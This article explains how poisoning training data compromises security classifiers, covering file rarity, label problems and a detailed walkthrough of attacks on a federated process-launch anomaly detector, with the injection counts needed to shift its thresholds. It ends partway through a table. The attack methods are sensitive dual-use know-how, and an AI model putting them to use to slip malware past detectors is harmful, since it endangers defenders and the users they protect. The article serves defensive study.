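# How Rare and Unusual Training Samples Can Compromise Security Classifiers

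## How security classifiers learn from telemetry, and how their training data can be tampered with

A security classifier is a program that sorts files, emails, network connections or account activity into harmful and harmless. Engineers train it on a large collection of past examples, called training samples, rather than writing its rules by hand. A learning algorithm uses these samples to fit a model that separates the two classes. Many of the samples come from telemetry, which is the records of files, processes, connections and account activity that monitored machines and services send to a security system. Attackers run some of those machines and send some of that traffic, so they can write part of the training data. Researchers call it poisoning when someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change what a model learns.

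The harm a poisoned sample does depends partly on how rare and how unusual it is, two separate properties that affect how strongly a single sample can influence a model. A file is rare when few machines have it, and unusual when its features are far from those of most training samples in its class. Both properties make it harder to defend a model by discarding odd-looking samples, because most distinct files in telemetry appear on very few machines, and nearly all of those files are unrelated to poisoning.

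### One file, from endpoint to verdict

At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe, which posed as a Flash update. It was newly released ransomware, soon known as Bad Rabbit. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company's antivirus product processed the file, and Microsoft's later documentation describes the same steps.

The antivirus client on the endpoint (the user's own machine) runs small models that classify most files locally. They could not classify this one, so the client sent a description of it to a cloud service. According to Microsoft, such a description can include the operating system version, the process that launched the file, the address it came from, system changes and API calls (requests a program makes to the operating system), and the file's size, hashes (short fingerprints computed from its contents)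 and signer. Several cloud models scored this metadata as suspicious, but not enough to block the file. The service then had the client lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network analysed the contents and estimated an 81.6% probability of malware. Because this was below the 90% blocking threshold, which Microsoft had chosen to avoid stopping legitimate programs, the ransomware ran.

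Meanwhile, the service ran the sample in a sandbox (an isolated machine) and recorded its behaviour, a process security engineers call detonation. A second network combined this behaviour with the file's static attributes and returned a score of 90.7%. By then, nine users had run the ransomware. When a tenth encountered it at 11:31, the service blocked it, and from then on it could classify the file by its hash alone.

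The second score exceeded the threshold by 0.7 percentage points. If bad training data had made the model very slightly less confident, it would have let the file through again. Poisoning can therefore matter even when it changes a model's scores only slightly, at least for files that score close to the threshold.

### How the models come to be

Software has to turn a file into a list of numbers, called features, before a model can score it. A Windows executable has many possible features, drawn from its header, its sections of code and data, and the table of system functions it imports. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) described the models behind Microsoft's cloud service at the time. One used more than 10,000 features of the file format, another used more than 6 million features of behaviour, and a third, a simple linear model, used more than 16 million features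 from mixed sources. With so many features, a file can easily have values that few other training samples share.

Each training sample also needs a label. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* that researchers commonly take labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs nearly 70 antivirus engines on a submitted file. The engines often disagree, so researchers either trust one engine or count the engines' votes.

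The training algorithm then looks for the model *f* that minimises the average loss over *n* samples, (1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *xᵢ* is a sample's features, *yᵢ* is its label, and the loss is large when the prediction is wrong. Every sample has the same weight, 1/*n*, but some affect the model much more than others. A handful of samples may determine the position of the decision boundary in a sparse region of feature space, whereas thousands constrain it in a crowded one.

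After training, engineers test the model, ideally on data newer than anything in the training set, then deploy it and repeat the process. Microsoft said in 2017 that it retrained its models continuously. The volume of data is too large for people to check many samples individually. In *Scalable Telemetry Classification for Automated Malware Detection*, Stokes, Platt and colleagues (2012) classified files from a telemetry set that covered 26.7 million files and 50 million computers. By 2018, Parikh and colleagues counted about 2.3 billion queries a day.

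A supervised classifier learns from samples labelled harmful or harmless. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like, usually without labels, and raises an alert when something departs from it. Suppose an administrator runs an obscure but legitimate tool at three in the morning. A supervised classifier may well pass the tool because it doesn't resemble known malware, while an anomaly detector may flag it simply because nobody has done this before. An attacker poisoning a supervised classifier needs the poisoned samples to end up with labels that help the attack, but with an anomaly detector it can be enough to make the harmful activity look familiar.

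### Where outsiders can write to the data

Anyone who runs software on a monitored machine produces telemetry, including attackers. In a talk, Parikh and colleagues describe how attackers generated synthetic traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, the credential that identifies a program's publisher. The attackers had guessed the main features, which were time, traffic and the certificate. The campaign targeted Windows 8 and came to light when the models could not classify an unusually high percentage of traffic. Microsoft's team then built more models on additional features to filter the fake reports out of the training data. In the talk's abstract, Parikh and colleagues say that attackers had sent fake telemetry to make malware samples look benign. The slides don't give the number of fake reports, so the poison share, the fraction of the training set that the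 attackers had written, is unknown.

Scanning services give attackers another way to tamper with training data, since they accept files from the public and pass them on to the companies that train detectors. The attacker chooses the file, and third-party antivirus engines label it. Attackers can also generate traffic directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025, describes efforts from around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter. When a vendor invites users to report wrong verdicts, each report is in effect a proposed label, so a vendor that accepts reports without checking them lets whoever files the most determine the labels.

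Tampering with security telemetry predates the current generation of models. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reported that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspect telemetry every month. In March 2013, the company's automated systems wrongly flagged three programs as malicious, including a Brother printer installer, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder) traces the error to an attack on those systems one day earlier.

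### Kinds of attack

The NIST taxonomy first separates attacks by when they happen. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker alters a harmful file or phishing page until the model misjudges it, but does not change the model. The methods can be crude. NIST cites a commercial phishing detector that attackers fooled by cropping, masking or blurring images. Poisoning happens during training and changes the model, so it can cause mistakes on files the attacker never touches again.

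Poisoning attacks differ in their goal. An availability attack tries to make the classifier useless to everyone. In one early example, which NIST credits to Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. An integrity attack tries to cause particular mistakes, such as letting one piece of malware through, while the classifier otherwise works normally. Availability attacks tend to be noticed because they lower the standard performance figures, which an integrity attack may not change.

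Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the tampered samples are labelled correctly. In dirty-label poisoning, some tampered samples carry wrong labels, as when an attacker gets known malware into the training set marked harmless. In clean-label poisoning, every tampered sample still has its correct label. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, built a clean-label attack called StingRay and tried it on Drebin, a research detector for Android malware. They took harmless apps and added some of the features of one chosen malicious app. The altered apps were still harmless and kept that label, but the detector learned to associate those features with harmless software. NIST instead defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls the samples but not the labels. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when an attacker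 submits malware that the labelling engines wrongly label as harmless, which NIST's definition counts as clean-label poisoning even though the label is false.

A backdoor is a learned association that makes a model err whenever a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. For example, if a few hundred harmless programs in the training set all contain the same otherwise unused value, and no malware does, the model may learn to associate that value with safety. It would then classify malware containing the value as harmless. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the trigger has to appear in both.

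*Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a knowledge base maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, lists biased sampling that suppresses "rare-but-critical signatures" as a way to poison training data. An attacker can do this without mislabelling any samples. If a harmful pattern appears in only a few training samples, changing the rest of the data can be enough to make the model discount it.

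### What the attacker knows and controls

Published attacks vary enormously in what they assume. NIST uses the customary scale: a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and its settings, a black-box attacker has little or none, and grey-box covers everything between. Suciu and colleagues found this too coarse for security products, where a vendor may use a well-known algorithm with secret features. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

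- Features: which of the model's inputs the attacker knows about.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
- Instances: which training samples the attacker has, or can approximate.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can actually change. Someone who writes an app controls the permissions it requests, but not what a third party's blacklist records about its author.

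The Drebin experiments show how much these assumptions matter. With full knowledge, StingRay made the detector miss half of the chosen malicious apps. When the attacker knew only a fifth of the features, the success rate fell to 3%, although the attacker's own substitute model had predicted 79%. When the attacker knew only a tenth of the training samples, the rate was 27%. An attacker who knew everything but could alter only the features in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, succeeded 32% of the time. A success rate from a white-box experiment is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. Secrecy is not a reliable defense, though, because hiding features did far less to stop the attack on an image classifier in the same paper.

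### Measuring the damage

Four measures recur in the experiments. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples that the classifier flags as harmful. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged samples that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful samples that the classifier flags). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful samples flagged, FP the number of harmless samples flagged, and FN the number of harmful samples missed. Clean-set performance is the poisoned model's accuracy or F1 on untampered test data. Attack success rate is the share of target samples that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

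Researchers prefer F1 to accuracy because harmful samples are usually a small minority. In one of Parikh and colleagues' tests, on about 2.1 million samples, the model caught only 2,177 of 23,359 malicious ones. Its accuracy was still 98.4%, and a program that labeled every sample harmless would have scored 98.9%. The model's F1 was 0.11, a much fairer measure of its performance.

F1 also has a blind spot. Parikh and colleagues also evaluated a model on an hour of live data, about 8.8 million samples, after removing features that gave the label away. The last two rows below are hypothetical and use their counts as a baseline to show the effect of poisoning that makes the model miss one more malicious file, or a thousand more from one malware family.

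| Case | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 625,324 | 136,947 | 29,540 | 0.8825 | – |
| One chosen file now missed | 625,323 | 136,948 | 29,540 | 0.8825 | 100% |
| A chosen family of 1,000 files now missed | 624,324 | 137,947 | 29,540 | 0.8817 | 100% |

The false-positive rate is 0.37% in every row. Losing the single file lowers F1 by less than one millionth, and losing the whole family lowers it by 0.0008. An engineer would have little reason to investigate a drop of 0.0008 in a model that faces different data every day.

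The Drebin experiment showed the same pattern. In 1,717 simulated attacks with full knowledge, half of the targets evaded detection, and successful attacks used an average of 77 poisoned apps, roughly 0.1% of the training set. The poisoned detectors kept 99% of the clean detector's F1 score, which had been 94%. According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, StingRay needs control of a large fraction of the training set. That is truer of the paper's image experiment, where poisoned samples made up between an eighth and all of some training batches, than of Drebin, where the cap was 0.5%. NIST still calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

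## The difference between rare, atypical, out-of-distribution and malicious

A sample can be odd because it is rare, because it has unusual features, or because it comes from somewhere the training data never covered. Any of these can be true without the others. Looking for odd samples is an obvious way to look for poisoned ones, but none of these kinds of oddness makes a sample malicious.

### Definitions

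A file is rare when its prevalence is low. If a vendor monitors *M* machines and *m* of them have reported the file, its prevalence is *m*, or *m*/*M* as a share. A file with *m* = 1 is a singleton. Prevalence depends on what the vendor counts as the same file. Security products usually identify a file by its hash, so changing a single byte creates a new file with a prevalence of one. Counting by name would instead group files that have different hashes. In *Lens on the endpoint*, Buyukkayhan, Oprea and colleagues examined the software on 36,872 Windows machines at one large enterprise in August 2015 and found about 1,300 files with different hashes that were all called setup.exe.

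A sample is atypical when its features lie far from those of most training samples of its class. One way to measure this is to average the sample's distance to its *k* nearest neighbours in that class, and to call the sample atypical if the average exceeds the value for, say, 99% of the class. A feature that is atypical in one class can be common in another. In the enterprise data, only 2% of the modules (programs and the code libraries they load) on the company's whitelist of approved software had no digital signature, compared with 89% of modules of unknown status and 97% of those that analysts had confirmed as malicious.

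A sample is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training samples, even if its features fall where training samples are common. Detection software uses only the features, so in practice it flags atypical samples. It therefore misses some out-of-distribution samples and flags some that are not out-of-distribution.

A file is malicious if it is built to harm the people whose machines it runs on. Labels are meant to record this but can be wrong. Whether a file is malicious is also separate from whether it poisons a classifier. For instance, the altered apps in the StingRay attack on Drebin harmed only the detector, not the people who installed them.

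### Hard cases

These four cases each have a different combination of the properties.

| Case | Rare? | Atypical? | Out-of-distribution? | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll tool that a company wrote for one machine | Yes | Often not, if its author used common development tools | Yes, if the vendor trains only on public software | No |
| Known malware repacked so that it has a new hash | Yes | No, if the features survive repacking | No | Yes |
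| Adware on a million machines | No | No | No | Analysts disagree |
| PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, started by a word processor | The file is common, the event is rare | The file is typical, the event is not | Usually not | Sometimes |

Adware causes problems with labels rather than features. At the enterprise, antivirus products raised so many alarms about adware and other low-risk programs that analysts put adware on a separate "graylist". Buyukkayhan and colleagues kept antivirus verdicts out of their set of malicious modules for the same reason. A training set labeled by antivirus engines would have marked many of those low-risk programs as harmful.

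In the PowerShell case, a model that scores files has nothing unusual to detect, because the file is a genuine Windows component found on nearly every machine. A model that scores events can detect the unusual parent process, but an administrator's script or an old office macro may produce the same event. Such cases are becoming more important. According to *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026), a press release from the security vendor WatchGuard, Windows' own programs and similar legitimate tools have become the main route of infection on the endpoints WatchGuard monitors.

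Unusual behaviour is better evidence of malice when the comparison group is very uniform. Buyukkayhan and colleagues reasoned that a popular Windows program should behave much the same on every machine, so malware borrowing its name should stand out. They looked for outliers among about 7,000 unknown modules that resembled popular approved ones. Their algorithm flagged 44 modules, and 37 were malicious, including 12 that no engine on VirusTotal had detected. The other seven were harmless, even though the group was chosen to make outliers meaningful.

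### Most distinct files are rare

In 2010 and 2011, Microsoft offered a free tool that checked whether a computer could run Windows 7 and sent back hashes of the installed programs. In *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence*, Jonas, Herley and colleagues analysed 13 months of these reports from 20.7 million machines. They counted 36.9 million distinct files. Just over half, about 18.5 million, appeared on only one machine, about 5 million on two, and 2 million on three.

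The company names recorded most often in the singletons were well-known ones, led by Microsoft, Symantec, Sun and Adobe. Microsoft accounted for 7.9% of all distinct files and 9.2% of the singletons. Jonas and colleagues concluded that many popular applications reach users in a form that makes individual files unique. They also compared two versions of Google's Chrome browser released ten days apart. Each version's folder held 64 files, and 63 of them had a new hash in the later version, although their names and sizes matched and they almost certainly did the same things.

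Half of all distinct files are singletons, but users do not meet singletons half the time. The average machine reported 756 files, and other machines had nearly all of them. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, gives the probability that the next reported file is new:

Φ = *N*₁ / Σ *k*·*Nₖ*

Here *Nₖ* is the number of files seen on exactly *k* machines. The numerator counts the singletons, and the denominator counts each file once for every machine that reported it. Jonas and colleagues put Φ at about 0.01 after 100,000 machines, 0.003 after a million and 0.0018 after 20 million. At the last rate, a new machine should report about 1.4 files that no machine has reported before. The measured number was about 1.6, and it had stopped falling after the first five weeks, when the study had covered only about 6 million machines. Jonas and colleagues estimated that doubling the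 number of machines would turn up another 14 million distinct files.

The singletons were also very unevenly spread. Some 77.5% of machines had none, while a single machine had 1,528.

This makes it very hard to keep a complete list of legitimate software. NIST maintains a library of file hashes for forensic work. The copy that Jonas and colleagues used held 20.1 million hashes but covered 0.26% of the files in their data. Part of the shortfall is because many programs in the library are for old versions of Windows or other operating systems, but most of it is because new files keep appearing.

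Rare files are also hard to label. In *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci studied 1.79 million files that Trend Micro's customers downloaded and ran over seven months in 2014. Almost two years later, they checked the files again against VirusTotal, a commercial whitelist and the NIST library. They labeled 9.9% as malicious and 2.3% as benign. Even counting the files they labeled only "likely" malicious or "likely" benign, they could label less than 17%. Each unknown file had typically reached only one or a few machines, but 69% of the machines had downloaded at least one unknown file.

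The Trend Micro data exaggerate how rare downloads are. The monitoring software reported a download only if fewer than 20 machines had fetched the file before, and it skipped whitelisted addresses, which removed updates from the large vendors. But the difficulty for training doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Only the labelled files can train a supervised classifier, and in this dataset the confidently labelled malicious files outnumbered the benign ones by about four to one. Nobody knows the ratio among the other 83%. For a model trained on the labelled files, the unlabelled ones may therefore be out-of-distribution.

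The pattern was similar at the enterprise, even though the machines shared an employer and an IT department. Buyukkayhan and colleagues counted 1.8 million distinct modules. The company had whitelisted 6.5% of them, blacklisted 534 as malicious, and did not know the status of more than 90%. Among the blacklisted file names, 95% were on fewer than 20 of the almost 37,000 machines. Most whitelisted names were also rare, with 95% on fewer than 100 machines. A rule that flagged every name on fewer than 100 machines would therefore flag nearly all the known malware and nearly all the approved software.

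### Most malware is rare too

Singletons make up an even larger share of malware. In WatchGuard's *Q2 2025 Internet Security Report* (2025), 88.19% of malware alerts from April to June 2025 concerned a file whose exact hash had appeared on only one machine. A further 9.18% concerned files on two to four machines, and only 0.08% concerned files on 100 or more. OpenText's *Cybersecurity Threat Report* (2025), which draws on tens of millions of endpoints, reports that 86.5% of malware variants were unique in 2024 and that the yearly share has stayed between 86.2% and 87.5% since 2019. Attackers produce a new version for each infection to evade signatures, which match files already known to be bad.

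The number of new files is much less stable than the proportion of singletons. WatchGuard reported a 1,548% rise in previously unseen malware between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the company's counts vary widely between quarters. The number of distinct malicious files it blocked fell from 420,304 in the third quarter of 2024 to 37,250 in the fourth. Vendors count only the malware their products catch, so these figures exclude undetected malware.

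Some malware is common, or at least persistent. Conficker, a worm that has been spreading since 2008, had two of the ten entries on WatchGuard's list of the most frequent malicious files in the second quarter of 2025.

### A classifier that ignored prevalence

By around 2011, some vendors had begun to treat a file as harmless if many machines had it and no product had detected it as malicious. Stokes and colleagues left prevalence, the number of machines that have a file, out of their telemetry classifier at Microsoft. They wanted to catch zero-day attacks, which are too new to have signatures, and polymorphic malware, which changes its code from copy to copy. Every new polymorphic copy has a prevalence of one, but so does a legitimate installer that the vendor has customised for one user, so prevalence cannot distinguish them.

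Stokes and colleagues needed a feature that would stay nearly the same when the attacker made a small change to a file. An ordinary hash changes completely after a small edit, so they used a locality-sensitive hash, which changes only in part. They cut each hash into overlapping pieces of three hexadecimal digits, which gives 16³ = 4,096 possible pieces, and used the presence of each piece as a feature. Variants of one malware family share many pieces, so the classifier could learn which pieces tend to occur in malware and use them to classify files that no one had seen before. Accuracy fell by more than 18% when they removed the feature.

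This is the repacked-malware case from the table. The file's exact hash appears only once, but its features resemble those of related malware. The approach probably works less well when an attacker re-encrypts the whole program each time, because little of the original is left for the hash to match.

Leaving out prevalence did not settle how much of the unknown software was malicious. The classifier predicted that 69.6% of the unknown files in the telemetry, or 4.27 million, were malware. Jonas and colleagues, working at the same company at about the same time, argued that at least 99.5% of the files in their own data were not malware. Neither number is reliable, because the first depends on a classifier's predictions and the second depends on counting a file as clean if Microsoft's products had not detected it. Still, most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups gathered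 their files. The upgrade tool listed programs that people had mostly installed in the usual way. The antivirus clients reported only files that no trusted authority had signed, either when someone installed them or when they were running undetected. An unrecognised file is therefore far more suspect among the antivirus reports than in the upgrade tool's lists.

### Out-of-distribution data without an attacker

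A detector can also fail on ordinary programs if they run in a different setting from the one its training data came from. Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured the size of this problem in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. The detectors they tested classify a program by its trace, a log of the files, processes and settings it touches while running. Researchers usually collect traces in sandboxes because it is easy to run thousands of samples there, but a product on a user's machine has to classify the program by the trace it leaves on that machine.

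The sandbox traces covered about 150,000 programs. An antivirus vendor had recorded the endpoint data, around a million traces from 26,000 programs, on customers' machines in the first seven months of 2018. Kaya and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs, then measured how much malware it caught.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
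|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | about 17% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | about 49% |

The 17% is a high estimate because the researchers chose those models by their scores on the endpoint test data. When they chose models by their scores on the training sandbox, as a developer without endpoint data would have to, none of the three types of detector caught more than about 11%.

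Part of the gap comes from the programs themselves. The vendor's earlier checks had dealt with the easy files, so the endpoint data contained only the rest. Almost a quarter of the malware there belonged to no known family, compared with about 5% in the sandbox data. Even when tested on sandbox data alone, the detector caught only 38% of such malware, compared with 96% of malware from known families. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test set the same mix of families as the endpoint set, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, although every trace still came from the sandbox.

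The setting accounts for much of the remaining difference. Related programs leave nearly identical traces in a sandbox, so a model can learn quirks of the sandbox instead of the behaviour of malware. Some malware also stops when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace. The sandbox-trained models learned to associate short traces with malware, but this association did not hold on real machines. The malware authors were trying to hide, and there is no sign that they wanted to change anyone's training data. But the effect on the model is much like clean-label poisoning, because correctly labelled samples taught it a false association.

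The same experiments show that atypical features are an imperfect sign of a new source. Kaya and colleagues added a filter that rejects the traces that look least like the training data. They tuned it to reject 10% of traces from the training sandbox, and it rejected 53% of the malware traces from endpoints and 39% of the harmless ones. All the endpoint traces were out-of-distribution, yet the filter accepted most of the harmless ones as normal. Detection improved only to 23.5% among the traces it accepted. Training on endpoint data helped far more but still left half of the malware undetected.

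### What a low count is worth

A rough calculation suggests that singletons are about seven times as likely to be malicious as files found on two or more machines, but that more than 99% of singletons are harmless. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 distinct files, or 0.5%, are malicious, in line with the estimate by Jonas and colleagues. Suppose also that half of all the files are singletons, as in their data, and that 88% of the malicious files are singletons, as in WatchGuard's data. Then 44 of the 5,000 singletons are malicious, compared with 6 of the other 5,000 files.

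These figures come from different years and populations, so the result is only an illustration. It depends heavily on the starting proportion of malware. If 1,000 of the 10,000 files were malicious instead of 50, the same assumptions would make 18% of the singletons malicious, but the ratio of seven would not change. Rarity can therefore help a defender decide which files to examine first, but the probability that a particular rare file is harmful depends mostly on where it came from.

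Rarity by itself is much too weak a reason to block a file. In the Microsoft study, 22.5% of machines had at least one singleton, and blocking all singletons would have interfered with every one of those machines. Jonas and colleagues suggested using prevalence to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong verdict on a singleton affects one machine, whereas a wrong verdict on a core Windows component could affect every machine, so analysts should spend more time on the common files. This is sensible for one file at a time but riskier as a general policy, given that 69% of the machines in Trend Micro's data had run some rare file that nobody could classify.

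Other features can better separate benign rare files from malicious ones. Rahbarinia and colleagues wrote software that learned simple rules from evidence such as who signed a file and which program downloaded it. With a target of at most 0.1% false positives, the rules increased the number of labelled files by 233%.

These same numbers are a reason not to clean a training set by simply deleting rare files, since that would remove half of the distinct files, nearly all of them legitimate. Such a filter would also be easy to evade. Prevalence is the number of machines that report a file, so an attacker who controls several machines, or can fake their reports, can make a file look as common as the filter requires.

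## Detectors that treat common events as harmless

Some detectors treat frequency as evidence of safety. Each time an event occurs and nobody detects anything wrong, the detector rates it as slightly safer. Some vendors were scoring files this way by about 2011. An attacker who can make a harmful event look common can therefore make it look safe, without having to get anything mislabelled.

Reputation scores assign this trust to things, such as files, web addresses or publishers' certificates, while frequency scores assign it to events, such as one program starting another. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula, shows how quickly trust can build up. If an event has occurred *m* times and nobody has linked it to an attack, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*m* + 2) that the next occurrence is harmful, which is 10% after 8 occurrences and 0.1% after 998.

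The rule assumes that the occurrences are independent and that somebody would have noticed a harmful one. Neither assumption is safe when an attacker produces the occurrences, because they all come from one source and can be harmless until the attacker is ready to exploit the trust. In the case Parikh and colleagues described, attackers exploited the same weakness by building up a certificate's reputation with synthetic traffic.

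### Comparing observed with expected frequency

A detector can score an event by whether two common things occur together less often than chance would suggest. This is more informative than a raw count, because so much harmless software is rare. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, studied a detector that scores process launches this way. In a process launch, one running program (the parent) starts another (the child). Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start cmd.exe, the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts cmd.exe. When it does, the user may well have opened a malicious document.

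Suppose that machines have reported *N* launches. The parent started something in *a* of them, something started the child in *b* of them, and the parent started this particular child in *c* of them. If the choice of child did not depend on the parent, the pair would make up a share p(parent) × p(child) of all launches, which is *ab*/*N* launches. The score divides the observed share by this expected share:

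p(parent, child) / (p(parent) p(child)) = (*c*/*N*) / ((*a*/*N*)(*b*/*N*)) = *cN* / (*ab*)

A score of 1 means the pair occurs as often as chance predicts, and a score near 0 means it is suspiciously rare.

If the parent and the child each appear in 10,000 of 1,000,000 launches and the pair appears once, the score is 0.01, because chance alone would produce about 100 occurrences. If an attacker then adds 99 launches of the pair, its count rises to 100, the parent's and the child's to 10,099 each, and the total to 1,000,099. The score becomes 100 × 1,000,099 / 10,099², or about 0.98, so the pair looks ordinary after the attacker has added about one launch for every 10,000 already there.

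The number of extra launches the attacker needs depends on how common the two programs are. If each had appeared 100,000 times instead of 10,000, the attacker would need about 12,500 extra launches to bring the score to 1.

The division also keeps the detector from flagging software that is rare but harmless. If an installer has started only five programs in the whole dataset, and one of them appears 10,000 times, the pair would be expected to occur 0.05 times by chance. A single occurrence then gives a score of 20, and the detector raises no alert. Kirichenko and colleagues wanted this behaviour because updates and installers constantly launch rare processes.

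They describe the score as based on pointwise mutual information, which is normally the logarithm of this ratio. They also describe it as always positive, but a logarithm can be negative (the base-10 logarithm of 0.01 is −2). The formula in a later report on the same detector, by Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, shows that the score is the plain ratio, without a logarithm and with small constants added to the counts and totals. It therefore cannot be negative. In the version of the first article on F-Secure's own site, Marchal, Karpuk and Kirichenko call the score "non-negative", which is more accurate.

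### A day of launches from 247 machines

F-Secure is a Finnish security company whose business products later became WithSecure. Its researchers did this work for SHERPA, an EU-funded project on how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights.

The detector learns from many machines, called clients. Each client keeps a table of how often each parent has started each child, and regularly sends the table to a central server. The server adds the tables together into a global model, which it sends back to every client. Kirichenko and colleagues used 247 real clients, each of which recorded its launches for 24 hours. Together the clients recorded 22,478,835 launches, covering 41,975 distinct parent-child pairs. The average was 91,007 per client, but one client recorded 5,610,402, a quarter of the total.

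The detector then ranks all the launches by score and sorts them into anomaly categories, where a higher category is more suspicious. The 90% of launches with the highest scores go into category 1, the next 9% into category 10, the next 0.9% into category 20, and so on, with each category holding a tenth as many launches as the one before.

The simulated attacker controlled one client and could alter its table for one update. The attacker had already found a way to take over a common program and wanted to make it start another common program. The first program started the second so rarely that the pair would look suspicious on every protected machine. The attacker could read the previous global model but could not see what the other 246 clients were about to send.

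### Three attacks from a single client

The simplest attack inflated the count of the target pair, as in the worked example. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on randomly selected anomalous pairs. When they added exactly the number of launches calculated from the previous model, the attack succeeded only about half the time, because the other clients' counts had changed in the meantime. When they added 20% more, it always succeeded.

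A few hundred or a few thousand extra launches were enough if either program was relatively uncommon, with a count in the tens of thousands. By comparison, an average client reports 91,007 launches a day. Some pairs needed many more extra launches. For example, postgres.exe starting conhost.exe needed 13,683 to reach category 20 and 145,920 to reach category 1. Even the larger number was only about 0.6% of all launches in the global model.

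The researchers also tried to raise the score by shrinking the denominator. An attacker cannot stop honest clients from reporting how often the parent and the child run, so the researchers put negative counts in the compromised client's table to cancel out some of those reports. This worked in 70% of cases when they aimed for category 1 and in 80% when they aimed for category 20. The attack was hard to control because the counts sometimes had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Some attempts overshot and produced a negative score, which put the pair in the most suspicious category.

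The last attack moved the thresholds without changing the target pair's count. Categories depend on rank, so a pair becomes less suspicious if enough launches with even lower scores rank below it. The researchers added launches of unrelated pairs, each combining two common programs that rarely or never start one another.

For fshoster32.exe starting chrome.exe, they added 9,047 launches across 616 unrelated pairs, about 15 per pair, which moved the target from category 50 to category 30. For OfficeClickToRun.exe starting rundll32.exe, they added 345,466 launches across 3,258 pairs, which moved the target from category 40 to category 10. Some captions in the article swap the two totals, but only the assignment given here fits the thresholds. An attacker has to fill the lowest 0.01% of the ranking to reach category 30, 0.1% for category 20, 1% for category 10, and 10% for category 1. The 9,047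 launches were 0.04% of the total, enough for category 30 but not 20. The 345,466 launches were 1.5%, enough for category 10 but far short of category 1.

The smaller injection would be hard to notice. It amounted to a tenth of an average client's daily launches, and the global distribution of scores looked the same before and after. The very lowest scores visibly changed, but Kirichenko and colleagues thought that ordinary drift could easily cause changes of that size. The larger injection increased the density of very low scores thirtyfold, which an engineer who monitored the thresholds at each update would probably catch. It was also nearly four times what an average client reports in a day, although it would not have stood out on the client that reported 5.6 million launches. Neither injection included the pair that the attacker meant to use, so finding the added launches would reveal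 little about the coming attack.

### Comparing clients with each other, and with their own past

The attack that uses negative counts is the easiest of these to stop. An honest client never reports a negative number of program launches, so the server can reject any table that contains one. The other two attacks use counts that are each plausible on their own.

One common way to find plausible-looking poison is to group all the clients' tables by similarity and discard those outside the main group. Another is to measure how far each table is from the global model and discard the most distant. Both depend on honest clients resembling one another, but when Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the score distributions of four clients, all four were completely different. A developer's machine may launch thousands of short-lived programs while it compiles code, while an office laptop may run the same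 few applications all day. Any limit loose enough to accept both would also accept many poisoned tables. The researchers rejected the two checks because of these distributions, without measuring how many poisoned tables each would catch.

Comparing a client with its own past avoids this problem, since a developer's machine today should look much like the same machine yesterday. The researchers took one client whose last normal table held 93,423 launches of 556 pairs and added the launches that the attacks required. The larger injections produced an obvious excess of low scores compared with the previous table. An injection of a few hundred launches, which is enough for some pairs, was still hard to see. The comparison also depends on earlier tables that haven't been tampered with, so it offers little protection against a client that was compromised from the beginning or an attacker who adds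 the launches gradually over many updates.

Marchal and colleagues later decided against this defence because the server would have to keep a history for every client, which they considered too demanding for a model that retrains frequently on large numbers of tables.

### Capping what each client can contribute

A client can influence the global model so much because the server adds raw counts. The busiest of the 247 clients supplied 25% of all launches, and the method would have allowed it to supply 90%. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore suggested normalising the tables. Each client would submit the frequency of each pair instead of its count. Every client's frequencies would add up to 1, so all clients would have the same weight.

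With 247 clients, the cap limits each one to 1/247 of the global model, or about 0.4%, down from 25% for the busiest client. But normalising also increases the influence of quiet clients. One that reported 9,100 launches would have had 0.04% of the raw total, so an attacker on that machine gains ten times as much influence under the cap.

The cap does limit the attack that moves the thresholds, because that attack has to fill a fixed share of the ranking. If *n* honest clients and *m* fake ones all have equal weight, the fake ones control *m*/(*m* + *n*) of the model. To fill a share *s* of the ranking, the attacker needs at least *sn*/(1 − *s*) fake clients.

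| Honest clients | Fake clients to reach category 20 | To reach category 10 | To reach category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 1 | 3 | 28 |
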